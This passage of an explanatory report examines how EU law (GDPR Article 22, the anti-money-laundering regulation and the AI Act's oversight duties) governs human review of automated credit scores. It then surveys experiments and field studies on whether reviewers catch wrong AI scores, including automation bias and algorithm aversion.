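| A trained reviewer reads the file and can reverse the result alone | No | She meets all the criteria in the guidelines |

### Money laundering checks

From 10 July 2027, a separate law, the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation (Regulation (EU) 2024/1624), will require a person's involvement in some decisions about clients. It covers banks, other lenders and life insurers, among others. Before taking on a client, these firms must establish who the client is and how likely the relationship is to involve dirty money, and many use software to do this.

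Article 76(5) allows firms to take decisions that result from automated processes or AI systems, subject to conditions. The system may use only data that the firm collected in its customer checks. The client must be able to obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, unless the decision concerns a report of suspected money laundering to the authorities. The article also requires "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness of such a decision" when a firm decides to start, refuse or continue a business relationship, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or to step up or relax the checks on a customer.

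The anti-money-laundering rule is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR, which lets a firm fully automate a decision if an exception applies and offer human intervention afterwards. The anti-money-laundering rule requires human intervention even if the client consents to automation. It also states that the intervention is meant to ensure that the decision is accurate, so the person who intervenes must be able to check its accuracy, not just sign it off.

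The regulation does not define meaningful human intervention, so firms will probably borrow the GDPR criteria. The scope of the duty is also uncertain. Read literally, it includes decisions to accept a customer, which would be awkward for banks that open accounts on a phone in a few minutes. The phrase "any decision" suggests that a person must intervene in each individual case, though a firm might argue that it is enough for a person to review the system's rules and a sample of its results.

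If a lender's system proposes rejecting an applicant because the repayments look too high, Article 22 of the GDPR applies. If it proposes rejection because the origin of the applicant's money is unclear, the lender must also involve a person under the anti-money-laundering regulation.

### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in a companion to the bill that later postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft from 20 February, shows the Commission's wording along with changes to it. The Commission's version dropped the "right not to be subject" and set out when firms may decide solely by automated means. It kept the exceptions but added that a decision could be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise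 than by solely automated means".

That addition would remove the argument about the three or four employees. The lender could automate its loan decisions even though people were available to make them, as long as it offered human intervention on request.

The February draft deleted the whole amendment. *Assessment of the first draft*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the deletion and urged member states to reject any attempt to reopen the issue. EDRi argued that the Commission's version could have made automated decisions easier to justify wherever a contract is involved.

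Member states still reopened it. Barczentewicz (2026) reported with some disappointment in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that by May the rewrite had returned in a milder form. The Council had restored the "right not to be subject" and moved the sentence about contracts from the article to recital 38, in the preamble. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not bind them as its articles do. Barczentewicz, who favours a bolder reform, called the sentence about contracts the Commission's most useful clarification of Article 22. He also objected that the Council was leaving the European Data Protection Board to specify criteria for decisions based on profiling, although the GDPR already gives the Board a similar task.

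Recital 38 would still matter to lenders. Under the 22 June version of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a firm may automate a decision even if a person could also make it. If several automated solutions work equally well, the firm should choose the least intrusive. The firm would then compare automated solutions only with each other, whereas under the 2018 guidelines a less intrusive human review can defeat the claim that automation is necessary.

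The country chairing the Council's talks does not seem to have considered this a major reform. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from 11 June, lists 17 ways the draft simplifies data protection and cookie rules, and none of them is a change to Article 22.

None of these versions would change what "solely" means, so the criteria for a meaningful review and the lesson of the Uber case would still apply. But the reform would give firms less reason to arrange such a review. A lender that could rely on the contract exception would no longer need human review to keep its decisions outside Article 22, though it would still have to meet the AI Act's oversight duties for its credit score from December 2027.

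EU ambassadors agreed on the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after failing to do so (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The only late change to the GDPR part that Rijo mentions would require the Commission to report on the burden for small companies. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

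Parliament has not yet adopted its own position, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. In June, a joint draft by two of its committees largely kept an earlier committee draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council can start only after that, and the present Article 22 stays in force until the two agree on a text.

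## What the AI Act asks of the provider and the deployer

The AI Act's oversight duties for the credit score start on 2 December 2027, whatever happens to Article 22 of the GDPR. They apply to both the software company that sells the score and the lender that uses it. The main provisions are Article 14 on design, Article 26 on use and Article 27 on fundamental rights. The July 2026 amendment changed only the starting date and details of Article 27.

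### What the software must let people do

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, using suitable interface tools. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. These risks include those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A provider can easily foresee that reviewers may confirm scores without opening the file, so it should arguably plan for this.

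Article 14(4) lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies. The software company might explain, for example, that its score is less accurate for people who have recently moved to the country, because their credit files are short. A reviewer who reads one file at a time will probably miss an anomaly such as a faulty data feed doubling the refusals in one town overnight, so the lender also needs someone to watch the totals.

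Under Article 14, overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when a system informs or advises human decision-makers, as the loan score does. The word "remain" suggests that covering the topic once in induction training is not enough.

The people overseeing the system must also be able to interpret its output correctly. A credit score of 62 could mean that an applicant has a 62% chance of repaying, which would be very poor, or that they are a better risk than 62% of applicants, which is fairly good. The provider can prevent this confusion by labelling the score with what it measures and showing which facts affected it most.

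Overseers must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The lender's reviewer should therefore be able to approve the nurse whose credit file contains someone else's debts. If the software can't produce a loan contract below a certain score, a reviewer who disagrees with the score still can't approve the loan.

Lastly, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure. This wording fits a factory robot better than a credit-scoring system. For the lender, a safe state probably means that new applications wait for a person to decide them, since automatically refusing or approving them all would also cause harm. At nearly 500 applications a working day, the queue would grow fast, so the lender needs a plan for handling it before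 the system is stopped.

Article 14 does not expressly require a person to approve each loan decision. Article 14(5) does require human confirmation for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. For credit scores, the wording suggests it is enough that someone can depart from the score in an individual case, and the word "reverse" suggests that this may happen after the decision.

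### How much oversight, and who supplies it

Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", but the Act gives no scale for this. A score that a loan officer consults on a €500 overdraft plausibly needs less oversight than one used to refuse mortgage applications before anyone has looked at them. A lender that automates more of its decisions should therefore expect to need stronger checks elsewhere, such as closer monitoring of refusals and a quick way to reverse them.

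Article 14(3) provides for two types of oversight measure, and a system may need one or both. The provider builds some measures into the system where technically feasible, such as an override function or a warning that part of the credit file is missing. The provider identifies others for the deployer to carry out, such as training reviewers or limiting how many files they check in a day.

The second type can take up a lot of the lender's staff time, because Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use. If the instructions call for at least five minutes on every refusal, and 3,000 of the lender's 10,000 monthly applications end in refusal, this takes at least 250 hours a month. Article 26(3) leaves the lender free to organise its own resources when implementing the provider's oversight measures, which is a weak excuse for ignoring one. The software company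 has little commercial reason to write such an instruction, since its customers buy the score to save time.

### The people the lender assigns

Under Article 26, the lender must choose overseers who are competent and properly trained, give them the authority to act, and support them in the role. The GDPR test for a meaningful review also includes competence and authority. The Act doesn't define support, but a reviewer plainly lacks it if they can't see the payslips, have only three minutes per file and have nobody to ask about a strange score.

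Some firms do not realise that these duties are theirs. A consultant who helps deployers prepare for the Act wrote for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that many deployers treat Article 26 as "the vendor's job".

The duty to train people to review the score is separate from the general AI literacy duty in Article 4. In July 2026, Parliament and Council weakened the Article 4 duty from ensuring literacy to supporting its development. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the stricter duty did not suit every kind of firm and burdened smaller ones especially. The amended article covers outside staff who operate AI on a firm's behalf, so it applies to reviewers the lender hires through a contractor. It also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply.

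The change matters more for the letter drafted by a language model than for the score. From December 2027, a lender will breach Article 26(2) if its reviewers don't understand the score, however much training it has offered them. For an employee who checks the letters, Article 4 is the only training rule in the AI Act, and it requires an effort rather than a particular result.

### Monitoring, logs and informing clients

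The lender must monitor the score in line with the provider's instructions. If the lender has reason to think that the score presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed, it must stop using the score and tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. It must report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider. The definition of a serious incident in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A score that unlawfully disadvantages women could therefore be a serious incident even if nobody is physically hurt.

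The lender must ensure that the data that goes into the score is relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that it controls that data. It must also keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, if it controls them. Those logs may record the score and the time of the decision, but not what the reviewer opened or why she agreed. A lender that wants to avoid Uber's difficulty in the Dutch courts should ask for a fuller record when it buys the system, and may want to keep that record for longer than six months.

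Clients have a right to know that the lender uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them, so a lender whose reviewers decide every case must still tell applicants about the score. This notice is separate from the explanation a client can request under Article 86.

Banks and other financial institutions already follow EU rules on internal governance, and the AI Act relies on those rules for some of the deployer's duties.

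| Duty | Treatment of financial institutions with EU governance rules |
|---|---|
| Assign competent, trained and supported people | No special treatment |
| Monitor the system | Met if the institution follows the financial rules on internal governance |
| Keep logs | The institution keeps them with its financial services documentation |
| Inform clients | No special treatment |
| Assess the impact on fundamental rights | No special treatment |

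The relief for banks covers only the "monitoring obligation", and it is doubtful whether that phrase includes the duties in the same paragraph to suspend a risky system and report incidents. A bank also can't use its general risk management to show that its reviewers are competent.

### The impact assessment

Before the lender first uses the score, it must assess how doing so may affect fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. Article 27 places this duty on public bodies, on private firms that provide public services, and on all deployers of high-risk systems for credit scoring or for life and health insurance.

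The lender has to describe the process in which it will use the score, how long and how often it will do so, and the groups of people likely to be affected. It must identify the specific risks of harm to those groups and explain how it will carry out human oversight. It must also plan what to do if the harm occurs, including how clients can complain. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. The lender updates the assessment when circumstances change.

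Many lenders will already have carried out an impact assessment under the GDPR. Since the July 2026 amendment, they may refer to the relevant parts of that assessment or copy them into the new one. In similar cases, they may also rely on earlier assessments, including the provider's. But a provider doesn't know how many reviewers a particular lender employs, so the lender will have to write at least the part on oversight itself.

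Article 27 requires a description of the oversight measures but not evidence that they work. A lender could truthfully write that a trained employee reviews every refusal without mentioning that she reviews 120 an hour. The authority would learn much more from an assessment that gave the number of files per reviewer and the time available for each.

### Fines

Under Article 99(4), a provider that breaches its duties, including those in Article 14, or a deployer that breaches its duties in Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A lender with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million.

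For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures. The July 2026 amendment extended this relief to "small mid-caps". The law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), describes these as somewhat larger firms with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. A lender with 600 employees and a turnover of €100 million would face a fine of at most €3 million, instead of €15 million.

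Article 99(4) does not list Article 27, so the penalty for skipping the impact assessment depends largely on national rules.

### Is awareness enough?

An authority can fine a provider only if it can show a breach, which may be difficult when the breach concerns automation bias. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) analyse the problem most fully, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. They believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found little in its drafting history to explain why legislators named only this one.

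Their first objection is to the remedy. Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider to enable awareness of automation bias, and a provider may conclude that a notice in the manual is enough. Yet a person who knows about the bias can still follow a wrong score, particularly when tired or in a hurry. Some measures, such as a lighter workload, may reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it.

The division of responsibility is also uneven. Psychologists attribute automation bias to many causes, including screen design, task difficulty, workload, fatigue, training and whether people have to answer for the outcome. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls most of the working conditions. But Article 14 mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties, and Article 26 does not mention it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two articles should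 be read together, so that the "competence, training and support" required of the lender include measures against automation bias wherever the lender controls its causes. This reading is plausible, but no court can have tested it because the duties do not apply yet.

Proof is also difficult, because awareness is a state of mind and a single wrong decision doesn't show that automation bias caused it. A reviewer who refused a sound applicant may have trusted the score too much, or may have read the payslips and made an honest mistake. Showing bias usually requires evidence from many decisions and often an experiment, which would be slow and expensive to run after a dispute has begun. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the working conditions, the information given to reviewers and the time stamps on their decisions.

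Even an expert may not know what the correct decision was. In the two scholars' hiring example, a provider treats a shortlist as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. The system selects 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The employer may still consider the shortlist fair, and EU discrimination law has relied less on such statistics than on context. If a recruiter accepts the shortlist, it is hard to tell whether she deferred to the system or exercised judgement.

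Lending has a similar problem, because an applicant the lender refuses never gets the chance to show that he would have repaid. Some errors are still clear. If the credit file belongs to another person, for example, the score is wrong whether or not the applicant would have repaid.

Laux and Ruschemeier also warn of the opposite mistake. A provider that fears a fine might fill the screen with doubts about its own score, and reviewers might then reject good advice, which would harm the lender and its clients. The Act doesn't mention "algorithm aversion", psychologists' term for the tendency to distrust algorithms even when they are more accurate than people. The two scholars suggest that legislators may have preferred human error to letting machines decide.

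They propose that the harmonised standards refer to current research on how people work with AI. The standards would cover all the relevant biases and apply to both the provider and the deployer. Ideally, someone would test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they expect little support for such a costly rule. A checklist of causes and remedies, verified by psychologists, would be cheaper.

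### The case for a duty on design

There are still good reasons to put a duty on the provider. The provider decides what the reviewer sees first and how many clicks an override takes, and a lender that buys finished software often can't change either. If many banks buy the same scoring software, one improvement to the screen reaches reviewers at all of them.

A design duty is also easier to enforce. Before any client is harmed, an authority can check in the software whether the score has a clear label, whether the reviewer can override it and whether the stop procedure works. It doesn't have to prove what a reviewer was thinking or whether an applicant would have repaid.

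Laux and Ruschemeier's reading of Article 14 strengthens this case. They argue that issuing a warning isn't enough, because the article requires oversight to be effective. On that reading, a provider that knows reviewers ignore its warning has to try something else. This seems the better interpretation, as Article 14(1) would otherwise require little beyond the instruction manual. But the provider's duty can't replace the lender's, since only the lender decides how much time its reviewers have.

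### What compliance might look like: the Spanish guideline

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), gives practical advice on Article 14 in a guideline developed from a pilot project with companies. The guideline is not binding, and AESIA planned to update it after the Act's amendment. One of its two worked examples is a system that proposes how much public aid a family should receive, which is similar to a loan decision.

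AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode to counter automation bias. The provider builds a function that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it to test and train staff before the system goes live. In the aid example, the system proposes an amount that doesn't fit the family's income and needs. The official has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right range. The lender could do the same with a low score for an applicant who has steady pay and no debts.

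This helps solve the problem of proof, because the tester knows which outputs are wrong, and a few dozen cases per reviewer provide much more evidence than one disputed refusal. However, AESIA sets no pass mark. It also restricts the mode to test environments, because a deliberate error among live cases could lead to a real error. Reviewers may be more careful when they know they are being tested, so a good result does not guarantee good reviews later.

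AESIA recommends more case-by-case review than the wording of Article 14 requires. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends that a person validate each action, even when there are many. It is wary of having people check only after the system has acted, since harm to someone's rights may be hard to undo. A lender that followed this advice would have reviewers validate all 10,000 decisions a month. The guideline doesn't specify how long each review should take, so the lender could formally comply with too few staff.

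Other AESIA recommendations would cost less. The system should record both its proposal and the person's final decision, which would let the lender count how often staff override it. Staff should take a test after their training. The deployer should have a continuity plan for when someone switches the system off. AESIA also lists 32 items of documentation for the provider and deployer, from user manuals to a document explaining how much autonomy the system has.

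### Guidance from the Commission

*Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission's list of plans for 2026, includes guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, on the obligations of providers and deployers, and on the fundamental rights impact assessment, with a template. None of the three appears to have come out by early December 2026. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) came out on 20 July but cover only the transparency duties in Article 50. In the preamble to the July amendment, Parliament and Council asked the Commission to have its support measures ready "in due time", without naming a date.

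Some providers lack information as well as guidance. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a hiring system built on another company's language model. They found that the model's developer might not disclose the technical details that the provider needs to show compliance, which makes the system harder for the deployer to oversee. A credit score that uses a language model to read bank statements could have the same problem. Article 25(4) requires the provider and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the necessary information and technical access. This agreement would help the lender's reviewers most if it covered the kinds of bank statement that the model tends to misread.

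## Whether reviewers catch wrong risk scores

Technical information and a clear screen protect a client only if the reviewer notices when a score is wrong. Researchers have tested how well people notice such errors, more often in medicine and public administration than in lending. The results are more mixed than warnings about automation bias suggest. People follow bad advice when they would have decided correctly on their own, but they also reject good advice, and sometimes they catch most of a system's mistakes.

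### What it takes to correct a score

A credit score is a prediction, so a single default doesn't prove it wrong. If the system gives 100 applicants a 90% chance of repaying, about ten should default if the scores are accurate. A reviewer can find a factual error, such as the nurse's mixed-up credit file, in a single folder, but would need hundreds of folders to see that the model underrates everyone with a short credit history, because any one of them may be a poor risk.

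To correct a score, the reviewer needs information that the model lacks. If she sees only the model's inputs, she has to weigh them better than the model does, and lenders use scoring models because they are usually good at this. She is much better able to correct the score if she also has a payslip, a letter from a former creditor or a phone call with the client.

The reviewer also needs time to check the risk score. In *Check the box!*, an experiment with AI that preselects job applicants, the quality of people's decisions depended on how thoroughly they verified the AI's output. A reviewer who has three minutes for the file, the score and the letter can't verify much.

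Finally, she needs some way of learning whether she was right, and lending is an unusually bad place to learn.

### Refused applicants never get to repay

A loan officer has to wait months or years to see whether a borrower repays, while a radiologist who suspects a tumour may find out within a week whether she was right. At 10,000 applications a month and three minutes a file, each of the lender's reviewers will check about 17,000 more files in the six months after approving a loan, and by then she is unlikely to remember why she approved it.

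If the lender refuses an applicant, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes appear in the data.

Because of this gap, reviewers see the bad loans they approved but not the good ones they refused. Suppose a reviewer approves 20 applicants whom the system would have refused, and four of them default. Those four defaults can be traced to her decisions. If she instead refuses 20 applicants whom the system would have approved, and 16 would have repaid, no report will list those 16. A reviewer who learns only from visible mistakes will therefore become more cautious, even if most of her mistakes are refusals of good borrowers, and she has little reason to question a low score.

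The same problem makes the quality of the reviews hard to measure. A lender can count the defaults among the loans it made but not the applicants it refused who would have repaid, so a review process that wrongly confirms hundreds of refusals may look excellent in the lender's accounts.

A lender can't observe whether applicants it refused would have repaid, but it can partly find out. Some refused applicants borrow elsewhere, and a credit agency may know whether they repaid, though the other lender probably picked the better risks among them and may have offered different terms. The lender could also approve a small random sample of applicants below its cut-off and accept the losses. If it assigns files to reviewers at random, it can compare strict reviewers with lenient ones, since the loans that only the lenient ones approve give some idea of how applicants refused by the strict ones would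 have repaid.

### Catching half the errors can still make things worse

A reviewer can fail by missing the system's errors or by overriding correct output, and the balance between the two depends on how often the system is wrong. Let *e* be the share of wrong scores, *h* the hit rate (the share of those wrong scores that reviewers catch) and *w* the share of correct scores that they wrongly override. After the review, the share of wrong results is

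*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

At the example lender, 300 of 10,000 scores are wrong. If reviewers catch half of them, 150 errors remain. If they also override 2% of the 9,700 correct scores, they add 194 errors, and the lender ends up with 344 wrong results instead of 300. Review reduces the number of errors only if reviewers override less than about 1.5% of correct scores, and this limit falls as the system becomes more accurate.

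If an experiment reports only how often people followed a machine, readers can't tell whether the people helped, because that also depends on how often the machine was right.

### 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany

The experiment closest to the lender's situation comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) tests whether human oversight prevents discrimination in hiring and lending.

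They first recruited 528 members of the public in the two countries to act as applicants. Each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible, which stood in for work. To simulate repaying a loan, each also received a stake worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and chose how much of the total to return to the lender.

The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality. In the lending task, the generic model misclassified about 8% of applicants and the fair one about 15%. The true error rates may be higher, because the researchers had too little data to set some aside for a separate final test.

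In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals, half from banking and half from human resources, each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third saw grades from the fair model and a third saw grades from the generic one. They had money at stake. A banker's payment, for example, depended on what a chosen borrower had returned.

Most participants would have earned significantly more if they had simply followed the AI. As a group, they earned no more with AI than without it. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, participants picked the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion and say they did not observe automation bias.

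Yet the AI influenced their choices. Participants favoured women over men without the AI, showed no gender preference with the fair model, and discriminated against women with the generic model, which strongly favoured men. The generic model also made participants less likely to choose Italians. The researchers had warned participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, but participants followed it as much as the fair one. This suggests that a warning in the manual may not prevent automation bias.

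Participants in the study showed both failures, overriding much useful advice, partly to suit their own preferences, and failing to filter out the bias in the rest. In the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) conclude that human and algorithmic biases can intersect instead of cancelling out. A headline finding of the project is that people follow a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one. They were reluctant to follow either, so this finding does not show blind trust. The EU Policy Lab (2024), which ran the study, had earlier reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

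The participants were a good match for a real credit department, since 94% had been to university and 55% often used decision support systems at work. But the researchers deliberately gave them the same facts about each applicant that the AI had. This kept the experiment clean but removed the main way a reviewer can improve on a score, because participants had no file in which to find a forged payslip or a paid-off debt. We can therefore learn a lot from the result about people who reweigh the same facts, but very little about people who check whether the facts are true.

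Afterwards, the researchers interviewed 13 of the participants, who thought they were better than AI at judging individual cases and "soft" qualities, such as how someone comes across in an interview. They complained that they got no feedback on their own performance or the AI's, so they couldn't tell whether the final decisions were right. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

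### What happened when doctors had a scan to check

Medical experiments come closer to real checking, because the doctor has the evidence in front of her and researchers can establish the right answer.

Researchers at a Beijing hospital asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to decide from 200 knee scans whether a ligament was torn. Each clinician read all the scans with AI help and without it, in random order and at least two weeks apart. The AI was a working system that showed its diagnosis and a confidence level. Before the test, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of its mistakes and told them not to rely on it completely.

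People often cite this study for its finding that 132 of the 290 errors clinicians made with AI help (45.5%) were cases in which a clinician was right alone but wrong after the AI gave a wrong answer. The researchers attributed these errors to automation bias. The study's breakdown of all 8,000 readings gives a fuller picture.

| AI's answer | Share of readings | Clinicians right without AI | Clinicians right with AI |
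|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90.9% | 88% | 99% |
| Wrong | 9.1% | 77% | 67% |
| All readings | 100% | 87.2% | 96.4% |

When the AI was wrong, its advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy from 77% to 67%. When it was right, which was far more often, their accuracy rose by more. Overall, they were right 96.4% of the time with AI help, more often than either they or the AI (90.9%) were alone. The study is known for its evidence of automation bias, but it is also one of the better examples of human review working, because the clinicians caught two thirds of the AI's errors and wrongly overruled it in fewer than 1 in 100 of the cases where it was right.

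The 45.5% is probably too high as well. In about 64 readings, the clinician was wrong without the AI, then gave the right answer after seeing the AI's wrong one. The AI's diagnosis can't have supplied those right answers, so clinicians evidently also change their minds about hard scans for other reasons. Some of the 132 changes for the worse may have had other causes too.

All 20 clinicians interviewed denied that the AI had misled them, and one said that its mistakes were obvious. The harm was concentrated in a middle range where the AI's output was fairly uncertain, and in that range clinicians did worse with its help than without it.

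If the lender's reviewers matched the clinicians, they would catch about 200 of the 300 wrong scores each month and wrongly change about 64 correct ones. That would be a clear improvement. But the comparison holds best for errors of fact, because reviewers can't see an applicant's future repayments in the file the way clinicians can see a torn ligament on a scan.

A study of breast scans had a much worse result. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

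| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is one of the clearest cases in the research of reviewers missing errors. More experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced ones got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

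The tasks differed, so any explanation of why the knee clinicians did so much better is partly a guess. But they knew how the AI failed before they started and could see when it was unsure, while the radiologists had just watched theirs get ten out of ten right. A lender's reviewers are closer to the radiologists in this respect. If 97 of 100 scores are sound, there is about a 74% chance that the first ten scores a new reviewer sees are all correct.

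### Advice that fits what people already believe

Reviewers may also be selective about which advice they accept. Two political scientists tested this in the Netherlands with decisions about teachers. Participants saw a prediction that a teacher would perform badly and evidence that contradicted it. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

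In the first experiment, 605 members of the public did not follow the algorithm's prediction more than the expert's. The second experiment, with 904 participants, varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether an algorithm or a person had made the prediction.

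The selective pattern did not appear when the two researchers repeated the design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, although the earlier experiments are sometimes cited as evidence about officials. This third experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority, using a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, many from ethnic minorities. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. They may be right, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the scandal from other differences between civil servants and the public.

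The Dutch experiments had no correct answer, so they cannot be used to calculate a hit rate or a rate of wrong overrides. They are relevant here only to whether reviewers treat the same score differently depending on the client. If a loan officer more readily believes a low score for an applicant with a foreign name, her review corrects errors for some clients and leaves them in place for others, and the average hit rate will not show this difference.

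### Polish job centres: almost no overrides

Laboratory studies leave out the employer, but Poland ran something like a national field test of that factor from 2014, when its job centres began using an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups. *Poland*, an AlgorithmWatch article by the researcher Jedrzej Niklas, describes how the system used 24 pieces of information, such as age, disability and time out of work. Some of these came from an interview in which the clerk had to match open answers to a fixed list. The group determined what help a person could apply for. About 30% were placed in the third group, for people with serious difficulties, and job centres had little to offer them in practice.

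The system was supposed to advise clerks, who had the final say. Early statistics indicate that they changed its result in just under 1 in 100 cases, mainly because they lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but also because they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. The rules also made it difficult to change a person's category, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society.

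A low override rate would be fine if the algorithm had been right 99 times out of 100, but this is very unlikely. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the Algorithms Misleading?*, concluded that it failed basic methodological standards. The data about unemployed people was unreliable, and the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of their results. Nobody knows the true error rate, so nobody can calculate a hit rate.

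Automation bias may not explain all of this. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. People who think a tool is useless are not trusting it too much. Many clerks may have accepted results they doubted because disagreeing took time and carried a personal risk. The outcome for the client is the same, but a lender that responded by teaching its staff about psychological biases would be addressing the wrong cause.

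Offices also differed in how they used the result. In many, the computer's result was in effect the decision, while others treated it as one part of a broader assessment, and some clerks adjusted it to what the unemployed person hoped for. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, groups the influences on such staff into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. A lender could well find that its branches review the same score quite differently, even under the same instructions. Poland decided to abolish the system by December 2019, after its Constitutional Court had ruled that the law should have specified which data the system could use.

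### A hotline where staff noticed the wrong scores

The best field evidence that reviewers can catch wrong risk scores comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and a tool shows them a risk score based on public records. For a time, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, so staff saw wrong scores without knowing it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) compares the scores they saw with the correct ones, which were calculated later.

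Staff changed their behaviour after the tool was introduced, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. This held even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override the recommendation.

The fault was accidental, and the staff didn't know that anyone would study their decisions, so two common objections to laboratory studies don't apply. Staff followed wrong scores less often than right ones, which shows that people in a busy office can tell the difference to some extent without anyone pointing it out. The study doesn't show that they caught every wrong score.

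Hotline workers have more information from outside the score than the Polish clerks had. They hear the caller describe what is happening to the child, which the score does not include, and can look up the family's records. The Polish clerks also held interviews, but they entered what they heard into the algorithm by choosing from set answers, and had little time for anything else. The two systems differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't prove that outside information explains the different results. It is consistent with the idea that, in principle, a reviewer needs such information to recognise a wrong score.

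### Who is better at the task?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, it expressed each one as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual results. A value of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

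On average, people working with AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

For lending, the average matters less than whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI did, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a loan officer does.

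Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with results from one research team, which used the same screen, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time for each task.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

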